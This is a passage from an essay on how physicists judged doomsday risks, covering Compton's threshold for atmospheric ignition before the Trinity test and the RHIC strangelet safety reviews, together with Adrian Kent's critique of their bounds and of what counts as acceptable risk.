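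Bethe was the best-qualified witness on the physics, but a weaker one on what Compton had told Buck. In 1976 he blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton. In 1991 he told Horgan that the danger was "still spooking" in Compton's mind, because Compton had never seen the calculations. By 2000 he was saying that Compton had invented the number, which would mean that Buck had reported it accurately. Bethe was not at the interview, and in 1991 he thought it had taken place in 1947 or 1948. His three explanations look like successive guesses by someone who was sure the figure was wrong but did not know where it came from.

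*Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 post responding to an OpenAI researcher who had used the ignition story as a warning about AI, goes further and suggests treating Compton's claims as apocryphal. One reason it gives is that the chance was zero, not "slightly less" than three in a million. Another is that Compton worried about hydrogen, which LA-602 quickly dismissed. Both points count against the supposed calculation but do little to discredit the threshold, because Compton could have decided how much risk he would accept without reading the calculations.

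Kent argues that the threshold was sincere. As far as Kent knew, Compton never tried to correct Buck's article. If she had misunderstood him, Compton could easily have said so, and he had a strong motive to, since the article portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity. Kent infers that Compton probably made the statement, and that he believed a real risk of three in a million was about the most the war could justify.

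Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and could have objected, but his silence is only moderate evidence for the figure. He may not have thought a Sunday supplement worth correcting, or he may have felt that the story made him look careful. Buck could have copied the remark about Nazi slavery from his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, but the number isn't in it, which suggests that Compton gave it to her in conversation. But the memoir also gives reason to doubt the figure, because its standard, a firm conclusion, is stricter than a limit of three in a million, and it was written closer to the events.

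Compton probably gave Buck a figure to convey how small the chance had to be. There is no good reason to think that her statement that the chance was smaller than that came from a calculation.

### What the threshold would have allowed

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. A three-in-a-million chance of killing them all comes to 6,900 expected deaths. The garbled version, one in three million, would give about 770.

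On the standard view of such gambles, anyone who accepted Compton's threshold should also have been willing to run a test that was certain to kill 6,900 people picked at random from around the world. That would be out of the question for a physics experiment in peacetime, but it might not have been in 1945. The Second World War killed perhaps 60 million people in six years, or about 27,000 a day, so it killed 6,900 people roughly every six hours. By this measure, a bomb that brought peace even one day sooner would have been worth the risk.

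The comparison counts only people who were alive at the time, not later generations. It also assumes that saving a life at the front justifies a death in Brazil or Sweden, where nobody had agreed to the risk. But it does show that Compton's figure was not absurd for an official to accept in wartime, if the bomb would shorten the war or prevent a defeat.

The remark about Nazi slavery appears to contradict the threshold. Taken literally, Compton was telling Buck that he would rather lose the war than run any risk of destroying mankind, which would rule out a risk of three in a million. The two statements are compatible if he meant only that extinction would be worse than a Nazi victory. If it would be 1,000 times worse, for example, a risk of three in a million would be worth running if the bomb reduced the chance of a Nazi victory by more than 0.3 percentage points (0.000003 × 1,000 = 0.003).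 It was reasonable to expect a much larger reduction in the summer of 1942, when Germany was at the height of its power and its best physicists were apparently working on fission.

This justification had gone by the time of the Trinity test, because Germany had surrendered ten weeks earlier, in May 1945. The remaining wartime benefit was a quicker end to the war with Japan, which is a much weaker reason to risk the planet than preventing Nazi rule. Buck's article contains no sign that Compton or anyone else reconsidered the threshold after the surrender. By then most of the physicists involved believed that the true risk was zero, so they may have seen no risk to weigh against the benefit.

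### Who knew, and how sure they were

Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, but there is little evidence that it went much higher. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, knew of the question by the night before the Trinity test, when, he later recalled, Fermi annoyed him by offering bets on the end of the world. Compton was willing to keep a decision of this kind to himself. In December 1942 he let Fermi start the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago, in the middle of a large city, without telling the university's president.

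The harshest account of the ignition episode is in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) by Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg argues that nearly every history is wrong to say that physicists had shown ignition to be impossible before they exploded a bomb. Future and Cosmos' *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018) quotes the main passages. According to Ellsberg, Fermi did not share Bethe's certainty. Hawkins, the project's official historian, told Ellsberg that the theorists never confirmed before Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki that the chance was zero. Ellsberg adds that, in any case, the experimental physicists would have known that a calculation can contain a mistake or miss something. Future and Cosmos also notes that there is no record of the scientists telling any president about the risk.

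Hawkins had sounded much more confident soon after the war, when he wrote in the official history that "science and common sense" assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. The two statements can be reconciled, because a calculation that leaves a wide margin gives a strong reason to expect safety without proving that the chance is zero. Hawkins may have been answering the stricter question of whether the chance was zero when he spoke to Ellsberg.

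Ellsberg also cites a source in which Fermi says before the test that igniting the atmosphere would take a miracle, and that he puts the chance of a miracle at "about ten percent". Jason Matheny, as director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeated the figure in a comment that CSET published, though only as "one account" of Fermi's view. A 10% chance would have meant 230 million expected deaths and is more than 30,000 times Compton's threshold. It is very hard to believe that Fermi meant it, because the line reads like a joke, it fits with the bets he was offering at the test site, and Bethe was sure that Fermi did not think ignition possible. Matheny also stated that physicists only did the calculations showing ignition to be impossible after the test. That is true of LA-602, but he overlooks the earlier work that Hawkins described.

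In a comment that Horgan published, the historian Alex Wellerstein takes a position between Bethe's and Ellsberg's. He does not accept all of Ellsberg's argument, but thinks Ellsberg shows that nobody could dismiss the idea as nonsense at the time. He suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject after the exchange with Dudley and played down how much effort and worry there had been in 1945. He adds that in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to work through the problem again from first principles. Breit's group improved on the method and reached essentially the same conclusion.

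Bethe's public statements give Wellerstein some support. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In March 1946 he wrote that existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins". Thirty years later he called ignition "simply impossible". The evidence had improved by then. But in 1991 he claimed that the answer had been absolutely clear before Trinity, and his early wording is a little more guarded than that.

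One part of Ellsberg's case is weakly supported. He contrasts the Americans, who kept the risk among themselves, with the Germans, who raised it with Hitler. A reader's comment on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog summarises the chapter as saying that Hitler then turned the bomb down. The story rests on the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. Speer had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 whether scientists could keep a fission reaction under control with absolute certainty, and got no final answer. He wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth under his rule might turn into a glowing star.

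So Hitler does seem to have heard of a danger of this general kind, although Speer's question was about runaway fission, not fusion in the air. But Speer wrote that he dropped the bomb project in the autumn of 1942, after the physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years, and he did not present Hitler's unease as the reason. Nautilus likewise reports that the German scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and that the money went to the V-2 rocket instead.

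## The strangelet reviews before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started

The fear about RHIC began in public, on the letters page of *Scientific American*, whereas only a small circle knew about the ignition question before the Trinity test. In March 1999 the magazine ran "A Little Big Bang", an article describing how the new collider would create matter that had not existed since the start of the universe. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes two readers' letters that followed. Michael Cogill, from British Columbia, asked whether physicists might alter "the underlying nature of things" in a way that nobody could undo. Walter Wagner had calculated that RHIC lacked the energy to make a small black hole, but he did not fully trust the result and asked whether the collider was definitely below the threshold.

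The magazine printed both letters that July with a reply from Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He dismissed the black hole as "incredible" but raised a danger that neither reader had mentioned, "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions would make strangelets. He added that strangelets would not be aggressive and that a doomsday was not plausible. Dar and colleagues wrote that he also compared strangelets to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact, and suspected that this comment had set off the alarm.

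On 18 July *The Sunday Times* of London ran the story as "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". It quoted John Nelson, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, as saying that any risk was astonishingly unlikely but that he could not prove it. (When Kapusta repeated the line in an after-dinner talk on a Danube cruise in 2005, Nelson shouted from the far end of the boat that the paper had misquoted him.)

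Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked two experimentalists, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss, and two theorists, Robert Jaffe and Wilczek, to gather the safety arguments into a single report. They produced a first version in October 1999. Three theorists at CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, wrote a separate paper at about the same time.

Jaffe and colleagues spent most of their report on strangelets and dismissed black holes quickly. Whether a collision can form a black hole depends on how tightly it concentrates its energy. A batter hitting a baseball releases far more total energy than two colliding gold nuclei, but over a much larger volume. Even if all the energy of a gold collision stayed within the flattened volume of the nuclei, gravity would be too weak to form a black hole by a factor of about 10²².

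### What a disaster would require

Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. A strange quark is heavier and normally decays into the lighter kinds, but in a large lump of quarks, strange quarks could lower the total energy. Two identical quarks cannot occupy the same quantum state, so each extra quark has to take a state of higher energy than the last. A third kind of quark makes another set of low-energy states available. Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 suggested that this reduction in energy might outweigh the strange quarks' extra mass, making a lump with roughly equal numbers of all three kinds more stable than an ordinary nucleus.

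Ordinary nuclei could survive even if strange matter were more stable, because a nucleus could turn into a strangelet only if many of its quarks became strange at once. Changing just one or two of them raises the nucleus's energy.

For RHIC to destroy the Earth in this way, strange matter would first have to be stable in bulk. The forces between quarks in such matter are repulsive on average, and in standard models it is stable only if one of the parameters is below its usual value. Jaffe and colleagues judged stability "unlikely, but not impossible". Experimenters had also searched ordinary materials for strangelets, which would resemble extremely heavy isotopes, and found none. A strangelet with a mass of 100 and a charge of 7, for example, would behave chemically like nitrogen, which normally has a mass of 14.

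Very small lumps would have to hold together too, because two gold nuclei contain only about 400 protons and neutrons. A small lump has a lot of surface for its volume, and the surface adds energy that makes the lump less stable, which is also why light nuclei are less stable than iron. Rough models suggest that strangelets lighter than about 10 to 30 protons would be unstable. Some heavier ones might last for a while, but none in the models lived long enough to be dangerous. To do harm, a strangelet would have to survive at least a hundred-millionth of a second, the time it needs to cross the apparatus to the shielding.

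The collisions would then have to produce a strangelet, the step for which theory comes closest to giving numbers. A strangelet is cold and bound by tens of MeV at most, while the debris of a gold collision reaches temperatures of 100 MeV or more (over a trillion degrees). One model starts from the rate at which real collisions form light nuclei. Each additional proton or neutron cuts the yield to about a fiftieth, and each strange quark cuts it to about a fifth. In this model, a strangelet with a mass number of 20 and 16 strange quarks would appear once in about 10⁴³ collisions. Another model, which treats the debris as a hot gas in equilibrium, gives one in 2 × 10²⁷ collisions.

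RHIC's planned ten-year total was 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so even the higher-yield model implies about a one in 10¹⁶ chance of making a single such strangelet. Both calculations are for a harmless, positively charged strangelet in collisions at Brookhaven's older accelerator, the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS). A negatively charged one needs more strange quarks and is harder to make, and both models predict lower yields at RHIC's higher energy.

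One speculative mechanism, "strangeness distillation", could make strangelets more likely to form. In this process, a hot blob of quarks cools slowly by shedding particles from its surface, leaving a surplus of strange quarks behind. Experiments at CERN suggested that the blob blows apart too fast for this. Searches at the AGS and at CERN, some sensitive enough to detect one strangelet in a billion collisions, had also found none.

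A catastrophe would also require the most stable form of strange matter to be negatively charged. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks each have −1/3, so equal numbers of the three have no net charge. Because strange quarks are heavier, a lump should contain slightly fewer of them, which leaves it positive. A positive strangelet would attract electrons, form an unusual atom and repel other nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that one with a charge of 6 would fuse with hydrogen at room temperature at a rate of about 10 to the power of −200,000 per second. Stronger forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but they would also tend to push the lump apart.

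Neither group found a reason to doubt the last step, runaway growth. A negative strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb part of it and become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues wrote, "We know of no barrier to the rapid growth of a dangerous strangelet." Dar and colleagues estimated that at about 0.3 billionths of a gram it would become too heavy for solid matter to support and would fall to the centre of the Earth. The planet might end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius, and if the conversion ran away, the energy released would blow it apart like a supernova.

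The theoretical case for safety therefore depends on the earlier links. Jaffe and colleagues stressed that a disaster would require several independent arguments to be wrong at once. But they gave figures only for strangelet production. The other links depend on expert judgement about a theory whose equations physicists know well but often cannot solve.

### Collisions that have already happened

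Both groups also used the cosmic-ray argument, so that they weren't relying on these judgements alone. Physicists had already applied it to the Bevalac, an earlier accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. In the 1970s some of them wondered whether the machine might create a different hypothetical form of dense matter that would swallow its surroundings. A committee met for a day and a half in January 1978 and decided that it would not, partly because cosmic rays of similar energy had been hitting the Moon for billions of years. Its findings filled one page. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the staff could not find any record of it.

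The argument works best against vacuum decay, in which a violent collision would tip empty space into a lower-energy state. If a collision had set this off almost anywhere in the observable past, the effects would have reached the Earth by now. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many such collisions there had been. For iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above, the answer was about 10⁴⁷. A chance of much more than one in 10⁴⁷ per collision would probably have ended the universe as we know it already. Multiplying that by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a ten-year risk bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. (Nobody could have observed a vacuum decay and survived, which complicates the inference.)

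One possible objection is that RHIC used gold, which is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Jaffe and colleagues give a formula for adjusting the count of natural collisions. If only gold nuclei qualify, roughly 10³⁵ collisions remain, and the bound rises to about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. Losing twelve powers of ten makes no practical difference here, but the same objection is much more damaging to the argument about strangelets.

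### The Moon

The Moon is a good place to look for strangelets because it has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike rock that contains iron. On Earth, they mostly hit light gases high in the air. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that, over 5 billion years, iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron in the lunar surface about 10²⁸ times at or above the energy of the AGS. At that rate, the number of collisions on the Moon reaches RHIC's ten-year total in about three seconds.

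This comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because most of those collisions were much less energetic than RHIC's. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, most of its energy goes into moving the debris forward. It therefore needs 20 TeV (20 trillion electronvolts) per proton or neutron to match two colliding RHIC beams with only 0.1 TeV per proton or neutron in each. Cosmic rays that energetic are hundreds of thousands of times rarer than those at AGS energy.

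A strangelet made on the Moon would also hit the surrounding rock at high speed, and it would have to come to rest without breaking up before it could start to grow. How often one would survive depends on how many strangelets emerge slowly, which nobody knew. Jaffe and colleagues tried four versions of their model. In the most favourable, the Moon was slightly better than RHIC at preserving strangelets, and in the least favourable it was several hundred thousand times worse. They assumed it was a million times worse.

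The table shows how the bounds follow. To get each one, divide RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by the effective number of lunar collisions.

| Lunar collisions that count as evidence | Number in 5 billion years | Effective number after breakage | Bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
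| Very heavy nuclei on iron, AGS energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no bound) |

Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on the figure in the top row. They argued that strangelets should be easier to make at AGS energy than at RHIC's, and that iron is heavy enough to stand in for gold. If both claims are right, the bound is one in 50 billion, but this strongest lunar bound then depends on the same kind of theory that it was supposed to check. If one claim is rejected, the bound weakens to one in 100,000 or one in 500,000, depending on which. If both are rejected, the Moon provides no useful bound.

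### Exploding stars

Dar and colleagues distrusted the lunar argument even more, because they worried about strangelets that form at rest relative to the centre of the collision. At RHIC, where equal beams meet head-on, such a strangelet would be almost stationary in the laboratory and could drift intact into a magnet or a concrete wall. A strangelet formed the same way on the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and would almost certainly shatter. The Moon could therefore have survived any number of strangelets that would be deadly at RHIC.

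The same loophole weakens the evidence from earlier accelerators. One CERN experiment had already recorded as many collisions between lead nuclei as RHIC would make between gold nuclei in 100 years, but it fired its beam at a stationary target, and the collisions had lower energy.

Theorists expected strangelets to form, if anywhere, among the fast fragments of the original nuclei rather than at rest in this way. Dar and colleagues assumed they would form at rest because that was the worst case, and looked for natural collisions that resembled those in a collider.

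Collisions like RHIC's also happen in space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet nearly head-on with nearly equal energies. These collisions are extremely rare, but a galaxy is large and old. If *p* is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet, then cosmic rays should have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy over 10 billion years. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of thin gas and would sweep up any strangelets in it, so the expected number per star is about 10¹⁶ × *p*.

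A strangelet inside a star would eventually convert it, releasing about 100 times the energy that an ordinary supernova puts into motion and light. A typical galaxy has around 25 billion stars and about five supernovae per thousand years. Spread over 10 billion years, the conversions would add 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* explosions a year to each galaxy. Dar and colleagues argued that astronomers could not have overlooked an extra 50% on top of the supernova rate, or 2.5 explosions per thousand years. That limits *p* to at most 10⁻¹⁹, which gives the ten-year bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

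They also considered stars that convert too slowly to explode. Such stars would still give off enough light to outshine their galaxy, which leads to the same limit. In the most pessimistic version, a star takes 100 times longer to be consumed than the Earth does, and the bound weakens to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Jaffe and colleagues thought this far too cautious. Counting iron as well as the heaviest nuclei tightens the bound by a factor of 10¹⁰, and counting collisions at AGS energy tightens it by another factor of 40,000. They put the resulting bound below 10⁻²¹.

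The supernova argument gets weaker as colliders get more powerful, because cosmic rays are rarer at higher energies. Dar and colleagues applied it to lead collisions at the LHC, which would have about 30 times RHIC's beam energy, and found a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller than RHIC's. With a similar number of collisions a year, the ten-year bound on the risk would be roughly one in 1,000. They advised finding better limits before the LHC's lead collisions began.

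### Loopholes in the bounds

The most thorough criticism of these arguments came from Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He said he was playing devil's advocate and did not dispute the theoretical case that strangelets were harmless or impossible. He argued that nobody can establish a bound of one in 50 million without being at least that confident in every assumption behind it. Physicists rightly ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being true in ordinary research, but a 1% chance of error is alarmingly high when the Earth is at stake.

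The lunar bounds fail if strangelets form only at rest, an assumption Jaffe and colleagues had called "bizarre". Kent pointed out that even without this assumption, the bounds fail if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make dangerous strangelets, because the Moon's surface contains too little gold or lead for its survival to be evidence that such collisions are safe. This second assumption is less exotic, since RHIC's designers chose gold precisely because heavy nuclei behave differently from light ones.

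He also found several gaps in the supernova argument. Dar and colleagues assumed that a strangelet moving at up to a tenth of the speed of light would survive hitting the hydrogen atoms in space. The risk bound varies inversely with the cube of that maximum speed, so if strangelets break up above a hundredth of the speed of light, the ten-year figure rises a thousandfold, to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Strangelets might also become harmless when they absorb hydrogen but keep growing when they absorb the heavier nuclei common on Earth. Or the particles they emit as they absorb matter might accelerate them back to a speed at which they break up.

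The most serious gap concerns strangelets that eventually decay. A strangelet that lasts for a second could start to grow at RHIC, because it would come to rest in solid matter almost at once, but in space it would decay harmlessly millions of years before any star formed around it. Jaffe and colleagues accepted in their revised paper that this compromises the supernova bound, though they called the scenario "highly contrived". They estimated that a strangelet light enough for RHIC to produce would decay much too fast to do harm.

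Short-lived strangelets do not weaken the lunar argument, however, because one made on the Moon comes to rest in rock as quickly as one made at RHIC. The two bounds mostly fail for different reasons. A dangerous strangelet could avoid both only if it were missing from the lunar record, perhaps because it forms only at rest or only from two heavy nuclei, and were also unable to survive in space. This is reassuring, but nobody calculated a combined figure, which would require a probability for each loophole, and neither group had those probabilities.

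Kent also questioned whether positive strangelets were entirely safe. On Earth, electrical repulsion would keep one from growing, but the pressure inside the Sun might overcome that repulsion. Physicists send equipment into space, so an old detector part containing a strangelet could conceivably end up on a spacecraft bound for the Sun. Kent thought the danger small, and pointed out that the objection applied to the lunar argument but not to the supernova argument, which covers strangelets of either charge.

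### "A comfortable margin of error"

Both groups initially drew much stronger conclusions than their bounds justified. The clearest example is the claim by Dar and colleagues that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, which is roughly when their bound on the total risk reaches 1. Jaffe and colleagues made the same mistake in their first version, which described the supernova limit as 10⁸ times lower than "the value required for the safety of RHIC". They took this value to be 5 × 10⁻¹² per collision. At that rate, RHIC would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, and the Earth would have only about a 37% chance of surviving.

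The lunar bounds in the first version were also ten times weaker than those in the table. The revised paper has 2 × 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the original figures imply 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. The original text described the last two as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A bound of 10⁻⁴ allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, or 600,000 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people. Kent wrote that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a number, and concluded that the four physicists must have been confused.

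In a note he added in 2015, he guessed how. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the chance of the Moon surviving them all would be *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster, but it does not rule out smaller risks. If the risk at RHIC is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon falls from 10,000 to one, and the chance of the Moon surviving rises to *e*⁻¹, or about 37%.

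The revised bounds have the same weakness, because Jaffe and colleagues again set the expected number of lunar strangelets at one. If the risk were exactly as high as the bound, the Moon would still have a better than one in three chance of surviving, so its survival is hardly evidence against such a risk. A bound with 95% confidence would require an expected number of about three, since *e*⁻³ is about 5%. That makes every lunar bound three times weaker, and 10⁻⁵ becomes 3 × 10⁻⁵. The correction is small compared with the uncertainties in the physics, but it makes the bounds less reassuring. The supernova bound is less affected, because astronomers can watch many galaxies and would notice the extra explosions.

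Kent's criticisms led to the revision of May 2000. Jaffe and colleagues tightened the lunar figures tenfold, largely by recognising that some strangelets would break up at RHIC as well as on the Moon. They dropped the phrase about a comfortable margin and declined to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They also conceded that if a critic insists on the worst case at every step, "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

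Kent thought this was adequate as a correction to a scientific paper, but it troubled him that it made so little difference outside physics. He understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original version, and newspapers and magazines had reported its reassurances. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek authorisation again or to publicise the changes. In April 2003, almost three years after the first collisions, the laboratory's website still directed readers to the unrevised report.

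### Whether theory is enough

Jaffe and colleagues maintained that losing a firm empirical limit did not weaken their conclusion. They wrote that the worst-case loopholes rest on arguments that "bend, if not break, the laws of physics". In their view, the case for safety had always rested on theory. They argued that negative strange matter is very unlikely to be stable, that small lumps of it are even less likely to be, and that gold collisions are very poorly suited to making them. They held that the cosmic-ray figures, interpreted with the same physics, confirm that the risk is negligible.

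This position is defensible, but the public had heard a different one in 1999, when the first version presented the cosmic-ray evidence as "ample reassurance". Harvard physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson had explained in *Nature* why people wanted such evidence: "The word 'unlikely', however many times it is repeated, just isn't enough".

The theoretical arguments seem strong. In the production models, the expected number of strangelets is at least sixteen orders of magnitude below one, and a strangelet would also need the wrong charge and an improbable stability to be dangerous. But the bounds are not fully independent of the theory. If physicists were badly wrong about strange matter, they might also be wrong about how strangelets slow down in rock or survive in space, which the bounds rely on. Dar and colleagues, who trusted theory less, admitted that strangelets are "an incompletely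 understood hypothetical form of nuclear matter" and that somebody can always invent an assumption that defeats any argument. Their example was a strangelet that stops growing at the mass of the Earth, which would destroy the planet but leave stars looking normal. They estimated that this would require the constants of the theory to take values precise to one part in 10⁴⁹.

### Twenty-five years of collisions

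RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 and ran for about 25 years without producing a dangerous strangelet. It did produce the hot quark matter it was built to make. *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) describes how the first experiments saw fast particles losing energy as they crossed the debris, and how a comparison run that fired deuterium nuclei at gold showed that the hot matter caused the loss. By 2005 the experimenters had concluded that this matter behaved as a nearly perfect liquid, with almost no internal friction, rather than the gas theorists had expected.

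The collider far outperformed its design. In the final run alone, one detector recorded 40 billion snapshots of the matter from gold collisions, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory. That is twice the number of collisions the 1999 reviews assumed for a year. The reviews calculated their bounds for 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so any collisions beyond that number raise the bound on the machine's lifetime risk proportionally.

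The collider's safe operation adds little to the reviewers' case. Even a trillion safe collisions would rule out only a per-collision risk above a few in a trillion, a limit tens of millions of times weaker than the one from supernovae.

Scientific American's *The last great U.S. particle collider is no more* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, an under secretary at the US Department of Energy, pressed a button to end RHIC's last run at a closing ceremony in February 2026. Engineers are now dismantling one of RHIC's two rings to make room for a machine that will collide electrons with ions.

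## How small the risk should be: Kent's calculation and the replies

Besides doubting the physics behind the RHIC bounds, Kent asked in his 2003 paper whether the bounds, taken at face value, were low enough to justify switching the collider on. He left out the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets and worked mainly with the ten-year bound from Dar and colleagues, 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

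### From one in 50 million to 120 deaths

Kent's calculation starts with the rule that a bound on the risk should be treated as if it were the true risk. A physicist could reject this rule because theory gives good reasons to think the true risk is zero, but the bounds were meant to reassure people who did not want to depend on theory.

Multiplying the risk by the world population, then about 6 billion, gives the expected number of deaths. A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ gives 120. The revised lunar bounds give 60,000 at 10⁻⁵, 12,000 at 2 × 10⁻⁶ and about 0.12 at 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Only the last is below one, and Kent doubted that even a one-in-eight chance of killing somebody counts as negligible. To keep expected deaths below one, the risk over the whole experiment must be less than one in 6 billion.

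Two assumptions turn this average into a measure of how bad the risk is. The first is that a gamble is at least as bad as getting its average result for certain, which is why people buy insurance even though insurers make a profit. The second is that the deaths of *N* people are at least *N* times as bad as one death. Together they imply that a one-in-50-million chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

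Kent then asked readers how many deaths they would accept if RHIC were certain to kill a known number of people, perhaps through a radiation hazard. He guessed that most would say fewer than about ten. He thought it clear that the government would never have authorised a collider certain to kill 120 people, and concluded that a risk as high as the bound would be at least as unacceptable.

This comparison is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it is open to doubt. If the 120 victims were drawn at random from the whole world, each person's chance of dying would be one in 50 million, the same as in the gamble. Someone who cares only about the risk to each individual has no reason to treat the two cases differently. But many people would refuse the certain deaths because they think it wrong to kill for the sake of an experiment, and they may not regard imposing a tiny risk as killing.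 Their refusal to sacrifice 120 people therefore does not show how large a risk they would accept.

### The radiation standard

Kent looked at how regulators handle smaller disasters, using the example of the National Radiological Protection Board, which set British guidance on radiation at the time. Its rules for solid nuclear waste capped the risk of serious harm at 10⁻⁵ a year, and operators had to keep reducing the risk until it fell below 10⁻⁶. A separate limit of 10⁻⁶ a year covered improbable natural events that could cause severe radiation injuries. These limits protected the people most exposed, usually a group of between a few and a few hundred. Such an accident would typically kill fewer than ten people.

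Kent summarised the policy as forbidding a risk of more than one in a million a year of killing about five people, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. For a world population of 6 billion, an extinction risk of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year has the same expected toll, and he rounded this to 10⁻¹⁵. He concluded that the acceptable risk must be well below that figure, because risk-averse people would want a wider margin against a larger disaster. The bound from Dar and colleagues, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is two million times higher than 10⁻¹⁵.

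The result depends on how many deaths the policy is meant to prevent. If the accident would kill 300 people instead of five, the same division gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. A regulator could also object that the Board was limiting the risk to each exposed individual. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of doomsday would keep each person's risk within one in a million, so the policy would then allow a risk a billion times higher than 10⁻¹⁵. To get the lower figure, you also have to accept that the permitted risk should fall as the number of potential victims rises. That principle is reasonable, but it comes from the argument about risk aversion, not from the limits themselves.

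The radiation standard is also far stricter than the test of one expected death. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year, a waste store would cause one death every 200,000 years on average. A risk of 10⁻¹⁵ a year adds up to 10⁻¹⁴ over ten years, about 17,000 times lower than one in 6 billion. A reader who thinks the rules for nuclear waste are too cautious can reject 10⁻¹⁵ and still agree that 120 expected deaths are too many.

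### Counting future generations

Destroying the Earth would also prevent future generations from existing. For a rough count, Kent assumed that 10 billion people would be alive at any time, each living 100 years, and that humanity would last for the billion years he gave the Earth. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, 10 million times the number alive at once. Dividing 10⁻¹⁵ by 10 million gives an acceptable risk of well below 10⁻²² a year.

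He called this step "controversial in all sorts of ways". He supported it by citing the Board's rule that people living at any future time deserve at least as much protection as people alive now. But that rule concerns people who will exist and might be harmed by leaking waste. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing people from existing harms them, and the rule doesn't imply that it does.

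Readers can test their own view by comparing a disaster that kills almost everybody but leaves the planet habitable with one that kills everybody. The immediate death tolls are nearly the same, so anyone who thinks the second is far worse places a high value on future lives. Kent accepted that this part of his argument will not convince those who disagree. The astronomer Martin Rees credits a version of the question to the philosopher Derek Parfit.

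The estimate of 10¹⁷ future lives also depends on humanity having a good chance of surviving for a billion years. If that chance were one in 1,000, and humanity otherwise died out fairly soon, the expected number of future lives would be 1,000 times smaller and the limit would rise to about 10⁻¹⁹.

### "Absurd"

De Rújula, who co-wrote the CERN paper, rejected the second step of the calculation, telling *New Scientist* in 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent offered the remark as a caution to anyone inclined to trust scientists whom an institution has chosen to defend its own experiments.

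On a fairer reading, Kent's calculation shows only that the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ does not exclude an expected toll of 120 deaths. Because the figure is a bound and not an estimate, it would be absurd to say that RHIC was expected to kill that many people. But the calculation still defeats the claim that the bound by itself proved the collider safe. De Rújula could have replied that the theory made the true risk far smaller, but then the reassurance would come from the theory, not the bound.

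Glashow and Wilson, the Harvard physicists who wrote that the word "unlikely" was not enough, also accepted the bounds without asking how low they needed to be. They gave no figure for acceptable risk and made no comparison with the limits that regulators apply to other hazards. Their 1999 article in *Nature* ended by calling it "reassuring to know that someone has bothered to calculate" the risks. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero pointed out in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001) that they repeated the lunar argument without mentioning Dar and colleagues' criticism of it.

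### What the experiment is worth

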